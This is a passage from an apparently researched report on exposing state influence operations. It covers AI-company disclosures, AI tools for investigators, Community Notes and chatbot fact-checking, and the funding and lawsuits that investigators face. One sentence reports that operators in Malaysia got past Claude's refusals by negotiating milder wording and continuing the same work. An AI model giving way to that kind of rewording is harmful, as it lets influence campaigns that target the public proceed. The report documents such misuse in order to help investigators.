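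The MEK case was much less visible. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and copy his style, then used it to talk to his contacts. As far as Anthropic knew, those contacts did not realise that AI was involved. A search of public posts could not have revealed these private conversations. A contact might have exposed them, but only after becoming suspicious.

The claim against the UAE needs the most caution. Anthropic linked the campaign with "high confidence" to government officials, relying partly on a file that readers can't inspect. Outsiders can look for near-identical posts from 4 June 2026 and a fake organisation that copied a real Swiss one. Finding these would show coordination and impersonation, but not government control.

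The report is also inconsistent about whether the campaign's testimony reached the UN Human Rights Council. Its overview says the operators wrote testimony that was "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The case study says Anthropic can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The council records its sessions, so outsiders could help settle the question if Anthropic published the testimony.

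Readers should also check the ratings. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the existing audiences of the accounts that posted them.

Several cases show Claude refusing harmful requests, which makes the product look safer. Anthropic also reports that some operators got around refusals, including in Malaysia, where they negotiated milder wording and kept building the same system. That detail makes the account more believable because Anthropic had little to gain from publishing it.

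### OpenAI's "false front" cases

Outsiders noticed at least one fake in OpenAI's October 2026 cases before anyone publicly connected it to Russia. According to Johnson, Lupa Media examined a TikTok video in March that claimed Ecuador's government was secretly recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. Seven months later, OpenAI attributed the video to Dark Clark, the Russian operation behind the supposed Latin American think tank.

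OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably ran the think tank because they had used ChatGPT to update their bosses on its wages, hiring and dismissals. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports these updates, and *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that they were the operators' main use of ChatGPT. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators creating campaign material with it.

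Interviewing the think tank's staff might not have revealed this, because an employee could have answered honestly about the employer and still been wrong. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes employees who apparently did their research in good faith. The think tank claimed to study Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India.

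But the operators had reasons to exaggerate their success to their superiors. The fact-check in Ecuador and the Bolivian government's denial confirm that some of the fakes circulated. Other claims need similar checks. In February, OpenAI likewise could not verify scammers' own figures for their victims and earnings.

The evidence about who employed the operators is also weak. They asked ChatGPT about Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology's employees might do that, but so might its partners or competitors. Anthropic linked its Central African user to the same organisation, but this does not confirm OpenAI's suspicion about a different group of people. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific organisation.

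The Iranian case should be easier to check because real online outlets published the fake journalists' articles, but OpenAI did not name the outlets. Withholding the names may spare editors embarrassment, but it prevents readers from learning that an article they trusted was part of the operation. According to Antoniuk, one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that does not show how many of them read the planted articles.

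### Who reported each operation first

The table below shows who first publicly reported all or part of each operation.

| Operation | First public report | Evidence | What others added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | T-Online, 2022 | Cloned news sites | EU DisinfoLab and Qurium mapped the network; the FBI found invoices |
| Matryoshka | Antibot4navalny and AFP, January 2024 | Repeated posts on X | CheckFirst and Reset Tech collected emails; Clemson studied Bluesky |
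| Portal Kombat | VIGINUM, 2024 | Similar websites | CheckFirst followed its material to Mastodon and Bluesky |
| CopyCop | Clemson, through the *New York Times*, March 2024 | Links between websites | Recorded Future found prompts; later evidence pointed to the GRU |
| Stop News | OpenAI, 2024 | ChatGPT use | VIGINUM and others found that its partnerships were probably fake |
| STORM-2035 | Microsoft and OpenAI, August 2024 | Fake news sites and ChatGPT use | Meta found a linked network after a tip from Google |
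| Central African radio | All Eyes on Wagner | The station's links to Wagner | Anthropic found scripts and staff contracts |
| The Wire by Acutus | The Midas Project | An email from a fake reporter and an AI detector | Journalists examined its links to OpenAI |
| Data Center Bandwagon | OpenAI, June 2026 | Prompts and internal work reports | Little independent evidence so far |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, August 2026 | Prompts and copied articles | Meta found related accounts; Fortune contacted listed experts |
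| Dark Clark | Lupa Media, March 2026 (one fake video) | A fact-check | OpenAI connected the video to Russian operators |

Outsiders published first in six of these 11 cases, companies in four and a state unit in one. The cases are well documented, most of them because several groups investigated them, so they can't show what share of all operations outsiders find. Adding the 214 operations from the dashboard of Meta's reports would reduce the outsiders' share to about 3 percent, ignoring any overlap. But that figure doesn't measure who found the operations either, because Meta found some of them through tips from others.

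The first group to publish a report on an operation may not have been the first to notice it. A company can remove a network without announcing it, a state unit can keep its findings secret, and a volunteer may not have time to write a report. Investigators also count operations differently. Meta now describes Doppelganger as one of several campaigns by the same organisations, but another investigator might count them all as a single operation.

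A full count of the operations that outsiders and companies have found, including those they never published, would help estimate how many remain undiscovered. For example, if outsiders had found 40 operations and companies 50, with ten on both lists, a standard estimate of the total would be 40 × 50 / 10 = 200. Together they would have found 80, leaving 120 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two groups search independently and that every operation is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups are more likely to find careless operators, and they give each other tips. This makes their lists overlap more, so the real number of undiscovered operations would probably be higher.

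## Using AI tools in an investigation

Some operations stay undiscovered because nobody has time to read the posts or knows the language. AI models can help with both. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates misuse for OpenAI, told EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project on Russian disinformation, that AI was especially good at large-scale analysis, spotting patterns and translation. He used to spend hours counting an account's posts by type and language. He said AI now does this roughly 100 times faster, though people still verify the results.

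Nimmo works for a company that sells such tools, and he gave no measurements. Speeding up one step also shortens the whole investigation by less than the figure suggests. If analysing accounts took 40 percent of the time, doing it 100 times faster would save just under 40 percent overall, because the other steps would take as long as before.

### Monitoring and translation

For *Piloting the Integration of AI-Driven Detection Methods to Counter Disinformation*, Stampe and Grimme (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, including police, military and crisis-management staff, and people who monitor social media for companies. Each also tried a dashboard containing more than 110,000 X posts about climate change. The dashboard could group posts, map networks, flag text that AI might have written and summarise what people were saying.

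In their own work, the specialists used AI mainly to sort and filter posts, transcribe audio and extract text from images, and people made the final judgements. The study shows what these specialists found useful, but it did not measure the dashboard's accuracy. It left out fact-checkers because their goals differ from those of security staff.

One specialist said the most popular topics and hashtags rarely matter in security work, where a single post can be enough if someone finds it early. A model that summarises the day's main topics could easily leave out such a post.

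Volunteers can also monitor which posts other people find suspicious. Indicator, a publication about online deception, runs a public dashboard of the X posts that attract the most fact-check requests to Grok, the platform's chatbot. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled 47,899 such requests from early 2026 and used a model that classified 24 percent of them as rhetorical or not questions at all. Of the posts Grok labeled true or false, it labeled about half true. A post on the dashboard is therefore disputed but not necessarily false, and the dashboard misses any campaign that real users haven't noticed.

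AI translation lets a small team follow influence operations in more countries. Anthropic describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who spoke no Arabic but used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated replies as they arrived. A volunteer could use the same ability to read a Telegram channel in Romanian. Anthropic did not measure the quality of the translations, so a fluent speaker should check any passage that an investigator quotes or relies on.

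Translation can also destroy evidence. A model translating Matryoshka's Spanish post about the "SvDP" might correct the party's name to FDP, removing the sign that someone had translated the post from Russian. Investigators should keep the original post.

### Grouping and labelling posts

When software groups posts by meaning, a person still has to read the results, because a group may include posts from people who merely discuss the same subject. One of Stampe and Grimme's specialists found a group on the dashboard "a bit cluttered" for this reason.

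A team can measure how well a model labels posts by labelling some of them itself. Wack and Warren had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Two people then labelled the same 100 answers. They agreed with each other on 84 percent and with Claude on 74 percent. When a person and the model both chose true or false, they agreed at least 96 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about which answers counted as mixed. A team with similar results could trust the model's true and false labels and read the mixed answers itself.

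### Labelling techniques with DISARM

Investigators often describe operations using DISARM, an open list of influence techniques such as "flooding the information space". Shared labels make cases easier to compare, but adding them by hand is slow. *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media* (Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that was given this job.

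1. The agent described the dataset without looking for anything suspicious.
2. It chose a DISARM technique and predicted what traces the technique would leave.
3. It wrote and ran database queries and Python code to look for them.
4. It scored the evidence from 0 to 10, then used all its results so far to choose another technique.

The agent tested 14 techniques on each of two datasets and made three claims about each technique. One dataset covered Telegram comments posted before Moldova's 2025 election, including comments from 584 accounts that researchers had already identified as bots. The other covered a Chinese campaign on X against Guo Wengui, a businessman and dissident.

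The researchers could check the claims because they knew which accounts belonged to each operation. A claim passed if the odds of belonging to the operation were at least three times as high for accounts that matched the claim as for other accounts, and the difference was statistically significant.

| Dataset | Claims that passed | Techniques with at least one passing claim |
|---|---|---|
| Russian bots on Telegram | 16 of 42 | 9 of 14 |
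| Chinese campaign on X | 8 of 42 | 5 of 14 |
| Both | 24 of 84 | 14 of 28 |

About seven in ten claims failed, and in a live investigation people would have to find the failures themselves.

Even a pass shows only that a pattern separated the operation's accounts from others, not that the agent chose the right DISARM label. Some patterns also look stronger than they are. In the Chinese dataset, 97 percent of the accounts that joined in August 2018 belonged to the operation, but so did about 80 percent of the whole dataset, a far higher share than an investigator would find on a real platform.

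The agent found more than 30 Telegram accounts that behaved like bots and that human investigators had missed. But it missed pairs of X accounts that repeatedly shared the same posts within minutes of each other, and Telegram accounts that kept posting the same links to AI-generated videos. Human analysts had used both kinds of evidence, so the agent was more useful as a supplement to their search than as a replacement for it.

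A run of 15 rounds took about 35 minutes and cost $11.40, which a volunteer could afford. Checking 42 claims at 15 minutes each would take a person much longer, ten and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 dates from 2025, and a newer model might make fewer false claims.

### Finding where a photograph was taken

In June 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 tests of how well AI models could identify where photographs were taken. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best and that Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the other models. Bellingcat repeated the tests two months later because new models had already appeared.

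GeoGuessBench's *AI Geolocation Benchmark* tested 15 models in early 2026, including some newer than those Bellingcat tested. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, named the right country for 95 percent of street photographs, with an average error of 134 kilometres. The test is small and unsigned, and its website gives the number of locations as both 100 and 73. Newer models have come out, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what AI can do now.

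A model's average error is a poor guide to its typical answer. If a model placed 99 photographs perfectly and one 13,400 kilometres away, its average error would be 134 kilometres. Users also cannot rely on a model's stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence averaged 100 percent, but it got the country right 90 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 averaged 69 percent confidence and was right 93 percent of the time.

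Researchers at Georgia Tech worked with Radu Casapu, the world champion of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, and other leading players. They found that AI models were almost as good as the best players at locating images but struggled to explain their answers. Casapu could point to a clue that another person can check, such as flat, wide signposts that are common in Spain but not in Portugal. An investigator should treat a model's answer as a starting point, then match buildings, roads or hills in the photograph with satellite or street-level images. Even a perfect match doesn't show when someone took the photograph.

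### Writing code and drafts

People who can't program can now ask a model to write software for collecting and counting posts. A journalist at Indicator used Anthropic's Claude Cowork to build a public tracker of how many corrections on X come from AI. The tracker's page, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, explains how it counts the corrections and states that about 5 percent are missing from the data.

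Mistakes in code can be harder to notice than mistakes in a translation. A program might skip deleted posts or count reposts twice and still produce a convincing chart. Investigators can test the program on a few accounts whose posts they have counted by hand, and should save the code with the data so that others can run it.

A specialist at a German federal agency told Stampe and Grimme that AI summaries were good for a "quick and dirty" overview. They are much less suitable as evidence, because readers often can't tell which posts support which sentence. The specialists they spoke to cared more about tracing a statement to its source than about understanding how the model worked. An investigator can give the model a numbered list of saved posts, require it to cite a post number after every statement, and check each statement against the cited post before publishing.

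### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, is the clearest example of how AI can take over volunteers' work. Users write short notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that also write notes.

The figures below for December, January and May come from Indicator. Those for June come from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

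| Period | AI share of displayed notes |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 11% |
| Early January 2026 | About 18% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from just eight AI contributors |
| June 2026 | 52%, from X's own AI writer alone |

In May, Indicator described the people behind the bots that write Community Notes on X as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. But Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's parent company, report that their own program wrote most of the notes displayed in June. The company was therefore the main source of corrections on its own platform that month, though users still decide which notes appear and the program's code is public.

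Miller and colleagues argue that AI-written notes on X supplement human-written ones. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had only AI-written notes and 30 percent had only human-written ones, counting notes that were not displayed. They also report that X displayed 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than just before AI began writing them.

Those figures are compatible with AI displacing some human-written notes. For every 100 notes displayed a day before AI, 186 were displayed a day in September. If AI still wrote at least 52 percent of them, people wrote no more than 89, a fall of at least 11 percent. This estimate is rough because it combines AI's share in June with the total for September.

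AI may have accelerated the decline in human participation in Community Notes, but the decline had already begun. According to Indicator, 63 percent of people who started writing notes in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44 percent of those who started in late 2024. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025 but says the number of active contributors had stagnated. Indicator also describes work by Zhou and Hou, who found that the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the expected trend after X introduced Grok.

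### How good the AI notes are

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) analysed notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18 percent of the AI-written notes, more than double the rate for human-written notes. R Street reports that, among notes that received a final verdict, raters found 88.8 percent of the AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of the human notes.

This comparison favours AI, because the AI writers could choose from posts that users had already flagged as misleading. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison of notes on the same posts. Over three months their program wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes using more than 108,000 ratings.

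X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. But the program had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received about half as many ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters gave AI notes a higher score, about 0.88 compared with 0.79 for human notes. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

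Raters judged whether notes were helpful, not whether they were true. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which matter most to people investigating AI-enabled operations. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that one AI writer wrongly corrected genuine footage of the "No Kings" protests in the United States and later posted a note acknowledging the mistake.

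In February 2026, X began testing Community Notes that AI drafts at a contributor's request, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Other contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes.

Even if AI wrote every note, someone would still have to investigate the accounts. Readers can learn from a note that a video is fake, but the note rarely shows that 300 accounts posted it for the same client.

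### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

Many people on X now ask a chatbot about a post instead of waiting for a Community Note. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. In Wack and Warren's sample from 2026, only 3.3 percent of the posts people asked about had a displayed Community Note. There were about 30 Grok answers for every post with a displayed note.

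Grok usually replies within seconds, but readers can't easily check its answers. Only 30 percent of the sampled answers included a named source or a link. About 60 percent contained vague references to reports or searches, and the rest included no evidence.

Measuring accuracy is difficult because professionals disagree too. Wack and Warren describe a test on 188 posts in which Grok 3 agreed with a human fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. Grok 3 is an old model, so the test doesn't measure how current ones perform.

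Asking a second chatbot to check the first one's answers is only a partial solution. Perplexity agreed with about 84 percent of the "true" verdicts and 80 percent of the "false" ones that Wack and Warren selected from Grok's answers. But two chatbots can make the same mistake if they rely on the same unreliable website.

Chatbots also depend on human fact-checkers. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking project, published 92 checks and investigations during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the attack and 214 times on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had mentioned the project 560 times in 17 languages.

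Many of these answers concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Posts on X claimed that footage of the attack came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, but Factnameh had traced key videos to the school. Through Grok, this finding could reach people who would never have read a Persian website, though Grok would have had less evidence to draw on without Factnameh's work.

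Fact-checkers can make their work easier for chatbots to find by letting AI companies' programs read their websites. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked these programs and another 22.6 percent didn't know whether they did. An organisation can check this setting in a few minutes.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes mistakes Grok made during the war. Indicator advises against relying on a single Grok answer about breaking news or images of conflict. An investigator can use such an answer as a lead, but should cite the evidence behind it.

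### Company teams and small teams

AI companies are automating detection too. After banning the account that produced pro-government posts in Kenya, Anthropic built automatic checks for similar behaviour. If these checks work, they can stop an operator before any posts appear, which outsiders can't do.

An AI company's efforts to stop misuse cover only its own products, so outsiders are still needed. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said some operators switch to open-source models when Claude becomes too difficult to use, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*.

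Anthropic's report also shows how much investigative work one office can automate. A Chinese government-aligned unit collected information on Catholic leaders, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Christians. The unit once had many teams of analysts, but by the time Anthropic banned its accounts, a single office was using Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. Claude translated and summarised sources, then arranged the results in a standard file on each person, including anything officials could use to pressure them.

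A volunteer group could use the same methods to follow fake accounts in 20 languages, though Anthropic reported how many investigations the office produced, not how many were accurate. A security service may accept errors because the people it watches never see their files and can't correct them. But a volunteer group that publishes a false accusation harms an innocent person and loses its credibility.

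There is good evidence that AI speeds up parts of an investigation, but less evidence that it helps outsiders expose more operations. Researchers could test the second claim by giving two similar teams the same leads, letting only one use AI, and comparing what each could prove after a month.

### How the tools fail

A model can report a pattern that isn't there, and later steps may build on that error. A military specialist told Stampe and Grimme that such an error "cascades right through to the end". As in attribution, uncertainty accumulates with each step. If five independent steps are each correct 95 percent of the time, all five will be correct only 77 percent of the time. Checking the results after each step is safer than reading only the final report.

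Other people may also be unable to repeat the work, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next day and its developer may replace the model. Tseng and colleagues reduced this problem by having their agent save its queries and results in a database, so anyone with the same posts could run the queries again without AI. Investigators should also save the prompts, the name of the model and the date.

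Automation can produce more leads than people can check. X offers AI note writers several lists of posts that users have questioned. In June the shortest list had 428 posts a day and included 24 percent of the posts on which X displayed a note written by a person. The longest list included 73 percent but had about 24,400 posts a day. A team using the longest list would have to sort through 57 times as many posts to find three times as many that received such notes.

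People's time already limits Community Notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X displays only about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. One reason is that X reduces the score of a note with few ratings:

score = average rating × *k* / (*k* + 9)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and the average is adjusted for how generous the raters usually are and for their viewpoints. A note needs a score of at least 0.40, which requires an adjusted average of 0.47 with 50 ratings or 0.76 with ten.

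Laprevotte found nearly 179,000 notes that passed X's other main tests and would have qualified with more ratings of the same quality. Among those at least 180 days old, 44 percent received no ratings from established raters after the first day. Investigators can lose good leads in the same way if software sends them hundreds of alerts every morning.

To save raters' time, X's own program rejects weak drafts and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It wrote 41 percent of proposed notes in June, but its notes received only 22 percent of ratings. Investigators can similarly limit daily alerts to the number they can read and have the software rank them.

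The tools also make investigators dependent on companies they need to watch. Tseng and colleagues' agent ran on Anthropic's model and software. A group using it to investigate misuse of Claude would be sending its leads to Anthropic. The company could also raise its prices, withdraw the model or close the account. Anthropic bans people from using Claude to profile activists and journalists without their consent, and an automated system might wrongly flag an investigation of fake activists as a violation of that rule.

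Running a downloadable model on the group's own computer keeps the leads private, but the model may be less capable and someone has to maintain it. A group that uses a company's model can still keep its data and code elsewhere, remove names it doesn't need to share, and check that another model can do the same work. Some of Stampe and Grimme's specialists couldn't use commercial AI because they didn't know where it would process their data.

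### Dividing the work

AI is most useful for work that a person can check against the original evidence. People should make the decisions themselves when a mistake could harm someone.

| Task | What AI can do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Filter and rank new posts | Choose what to watch and read some rejected posts |
| Translation | Translate everything for a first reading | Have a fluent speaker check important passages |
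| Grouping posts | Suggest posts and accounts that belong together | Compare them with ordinary users and read their posts |
| Geolocation | Suggest where to look | Match landmarks with independent images |
| Collection code | Write and correct the program | Test it against a hand count |
| DISARM labels | Suggest techniques and ways to test for them | Confirm each label and look for missed timing patterns |
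| Drafting | Write a first version from saved evidence | Check every statement against its source |
| Attribution | Organise the evidence and suggest other explanations | Decide who is responsible, how sure to be and whether to publish |

Investigators can easily neglect to read a sample of the posts the software rejects, because it shows them only on request. Suppose it rejects 10,000 posts, and an investigator reads 200 randomly chosen ones and finds none from the operation. The investigator can then be about 95 percent confident that no more than 150 of the rejected posts, or 1.5 percent, came from the operation. If missing even one post could matter, the investigator needs to read more of the rejected posts or search them another way.

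## Keeping investigators funded and safe

AI tools are little help to a group that has lost its grant or is spending its budget on lawyers. Since 2024, outside investigators have faced both problems, largely because of US government decisions and lawsuits in American courts.

### Who pays for the work

Volunteers mostly donate their time. Nonprofits rely on grants from governments and foundations, university labs on research grants and their universities, and firms on clients. The US government was an important donor in central and eastern Europe, where it had funded independent journalism since the 1980s.

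Transitions, a magazine about the region, reported in early 2026 that US aid cuts could be costing the region's EU members $30 million to $35 million a year. Ukraine, which is outside the EU, lost more American aid than any other country. The aid supported many kinds of media and civil society groups, so only part of the loss fell on those who investigate influence operations.

The damage depended on whether groups could find other donors. Marius Dragomir, who directs the Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank, told the magazine that Czech and Polish groups had turned to local donors, EU programmes and Nordic funds. Groups in Hungary and Bulgaria had few alternatives, because local philanthropy was weak and many of the groups were already under political pressure. Both countries had elections due in April 2026.

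American researchers lost funding too. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds university research, began cancelling grants for work on misinformation. The Guardian (2026) quoted a former official who said that the US programme for internet freedom had been "effectively gutted" and had issued no grants that year.

The new funding is much smaller. The European Commission offered €6 million to a single project supporting research on online platforms, with applications due by 1 October 2026. The project must pass at least €3.6 million to other organisations. It will run for 24 to 30 months, so the grant comes to between €2.4 million and €3 million a year. According to Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis*, the International Fact-Checking Network gave $30,000 each to 25 of 51 eligible applicants. Each grant would pay for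 six months of access to X's data interface, with nothing left for wages.

Dragomir also criticises the EU for putting much of its money into short projects that map disinformation. A 30-month grant is long enough to study an election, but Matryoshka has already run for more than three years.

DFRLab's Digital Sherlocks programme, which teaches journalists, researchers and civil society groups to investigate with public evidence, also stopped for a while. In early 2026 DFRLab announced that the programme would return, without explaining the pause, and the new course began on 5 June. *About the Digital Sherlocks* reports over 4,000 people trained in eight online courses, or about 500 per course. The training is free but only in English, which limits its value in the countries where investigators are scarcest.

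### Lawsuits and congressional inquiries

Legal pressure can close a lab even at a rich university. In May 2023 America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued the people and institutions behind the Election Integrity Partnership, which had tracked rumours about voting in 2020, and the Virality Project, which had tracked rumours about COVID-19 vaccines. The defendants included Stanford University, Graphika and DFRLab. Jim Jordan, a Republican who led a House investigation into alleged censorship, sent subpoenas about the same work.

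Renée DiResta helped lead both projects at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a lab that studied the misuse of social media. In *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) writes that Stanford spent millions of dollars on the legal fight and then shut the lab because of the lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. DiResta lost her job. America First Legal dates the closure to June 2024 and also mentions its lawsuit and Jordan's investigation when describing it. Stanford said at the time that some of the lab's work, including on child safety, would continue. But the Election Integrity Partnership did not operate during the 2024 presidential election.

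A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 1 July 2026, two years after the lab closed. House Republicans have since turned their attention to European regulation and published the European Commission's decision against X.

X has sued two nonprofits that criticised it. Neither mainly studies influence operations, but both cases could affect people who do. One of them, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), had scraped posts from X for research on hate speech and disinformation. X accused CCDH of breaking the platform's terms of service and running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

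X appealed. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, one judge questioned the damages X was claiming, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. No ruling had appeared by early December. If X wins, an American researcher who scrapes its site could face much higher costs than before.

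The other case has gone better for X, which sued Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, over its report that advertisements were appearing next to neo-Nazi posts. In August 2024 a Texas judge refused to dismiss the suit, partly because the report had targeted advertisers based in the state, such as AT&T, according to Fortune (2024). In April 2026 a judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about how it edits its work (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*).

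X is also suing Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A US appeals court allowed those cases to continue because Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars, and even if it wins every case, it has had to pay lawyers in several countries because of its reporting on X.

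The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer and competition regulator, opened its own investigation of Media Matters. In August 2025 a judge blocked the investigation with a preliminary injunction, finding that the agency had acted out of "retaliatory animus", as Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025) reports.

### US visa restrictions

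A US immigration policy threatens foreign researchers, fact-checkers and platform safety staff with visa refusals, detention and deportation if officials consider them complicit in censoring Americans. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has defended the policy by arguing that foreign officials censor American companies and residents without authority.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members include citizens and non-citizens, sued in March 2026. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the visa policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. In the Reuters story *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*, Raymond (2026) quotes him as saying that non-citizens could reasonably fear for their status "simply because they work in content moderation", even if they had no foreign government power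 and had not helped any government censor people. Boasberg's point answers Rubio's argument, because the policy covered many more people than the officials Rubio complained about.

The government and the coalition then disagreed about how much of the policy the judge had suspended. On 4 November he sided with the coalition, according to the list of filings on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page. The institute, which represents the coalition, reports that some researchers had already cut back their work or withdrawn from public debate. The suspension may not reassure them, because it lasts only while the case continues and a higher court could lift it.

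CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, brought a separate case to prevent his detention and deportation. A judge dismissed it on 8 September. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action", but she concluded that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction. CCDH asked her to extend the order protecting him from detention.

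### The case against the investigators

The critics have a stronger argument than the one America First Legal took to court. The Election Integrity Partnership reported posts to platforms, and it studied rumours spread by real Americans as well as by fake accounts. Much of what it examined was lawful speech. By DiResta's own account, platforms acted on about a third of the reports. They usually added a label, but a label can still discredit a debatable claim. The person who posted the claim would not normally learn that a university project had reported it, and so could not reply.

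Critics also say that investigators choose their targets for political reasons. The Gateway Pundit, a conservative website owned by Jim Hoft, one of the plaintiffs, appeared in 19 of the partnership's case files. DiResta explains that the site was one of the main sources of false stories about a stolen election, and that the partnership invited both the Democratic and Republican parties to send tips. But those stories came mainly from one side, so a group that chose to investigate them could apply its rules evenly and still report one party's supporters far more often. Volunteers who organised against Russian propaganda face a similar objection when they overlook a network that supports Ukraine.

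The third complaint is that investigators depend on governments. Election officials sent tips to the partnership, and Stanford and the University of Washington later received federal money to study misinformation. A group that relies on government grants may be reluctant to investigate the government that pays it. Officials might also use researchers to request removals that the officials could not legally demand.

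Judges have taken the worry about officials seriously. In December 2025 a magistrate judge in Texas found that people who had posted about COVID-19 vaccines had adequately alleged that federal officials pressed platforms to remove posts that broke no platform rule. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that officials applied this pressure. In *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*, Goldman doubts the judge's reasoning and expects plaintiffs to need a closer link between the pressure and particular posts.

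The same judge rejected the claims against Stanford because the plaintiffs had not alleged any facts showing that Stanford caused a platform to depart from its own policies. The America First Legal case tested that question with evidence, since the plaintiffs could demand documents and testimony. The judge, Terry Doughty, was not biased towards the researchers. In 2023 he had restricted much of the federal government from contacting platforms, in a related case that the Supreme Court later threw out.

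This time Doughty agreed that the plaintiffs had found no factual basis for concluding that either project coerced a platform into censoring them. Only one case file included posts by Jill Hines, an activist who opposed COVID-19 restrictions. An analyst had marked the file as outside the project's scope, and nobody had sent it to a platform. The researchers did report some Gateway Pundit posts, but platforms sometimes decided that these broke no rules. In one case Facebook had added a label hours before the researchers contacted the company. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) quotes the judge as observing that Facebook had had its own policies on misleading election claims since 2016.

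Critics widely repeated the claim that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. But DiResta says the figure came from a study after the election that counted all the tweets in the most popular rumours.

The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that these researchers forced platforms to censor people, but it leaves open whether researchers should report lawful posts by real people. Doughty dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not connect their own treatment to the researchers, and he did not have to decide whether the projects chose their subjects fairly.

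Investigators can avoid much of this problem by reporting accounts for deceiving others about who runs them, regardless of the opinions those accounts post. Because they will sometimes be wrong about who is real, they should also keep a public log of what they report, which rule they think each account broke, and what the platform did. They can leave names out of the log until the evidence is strong. Jordan, rather than the partnership, released the files the partnership had sent to platforms. Publishing such a log from the start gives critics less reason to suspect a secret arrangement.

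### Anonymous volunteers

The leader of antibot4navalny spoke to The Record through an encrypted app and did not give a name. People who expose Russian state operations have good reason to be careful, especially if they have relatives in Russia.

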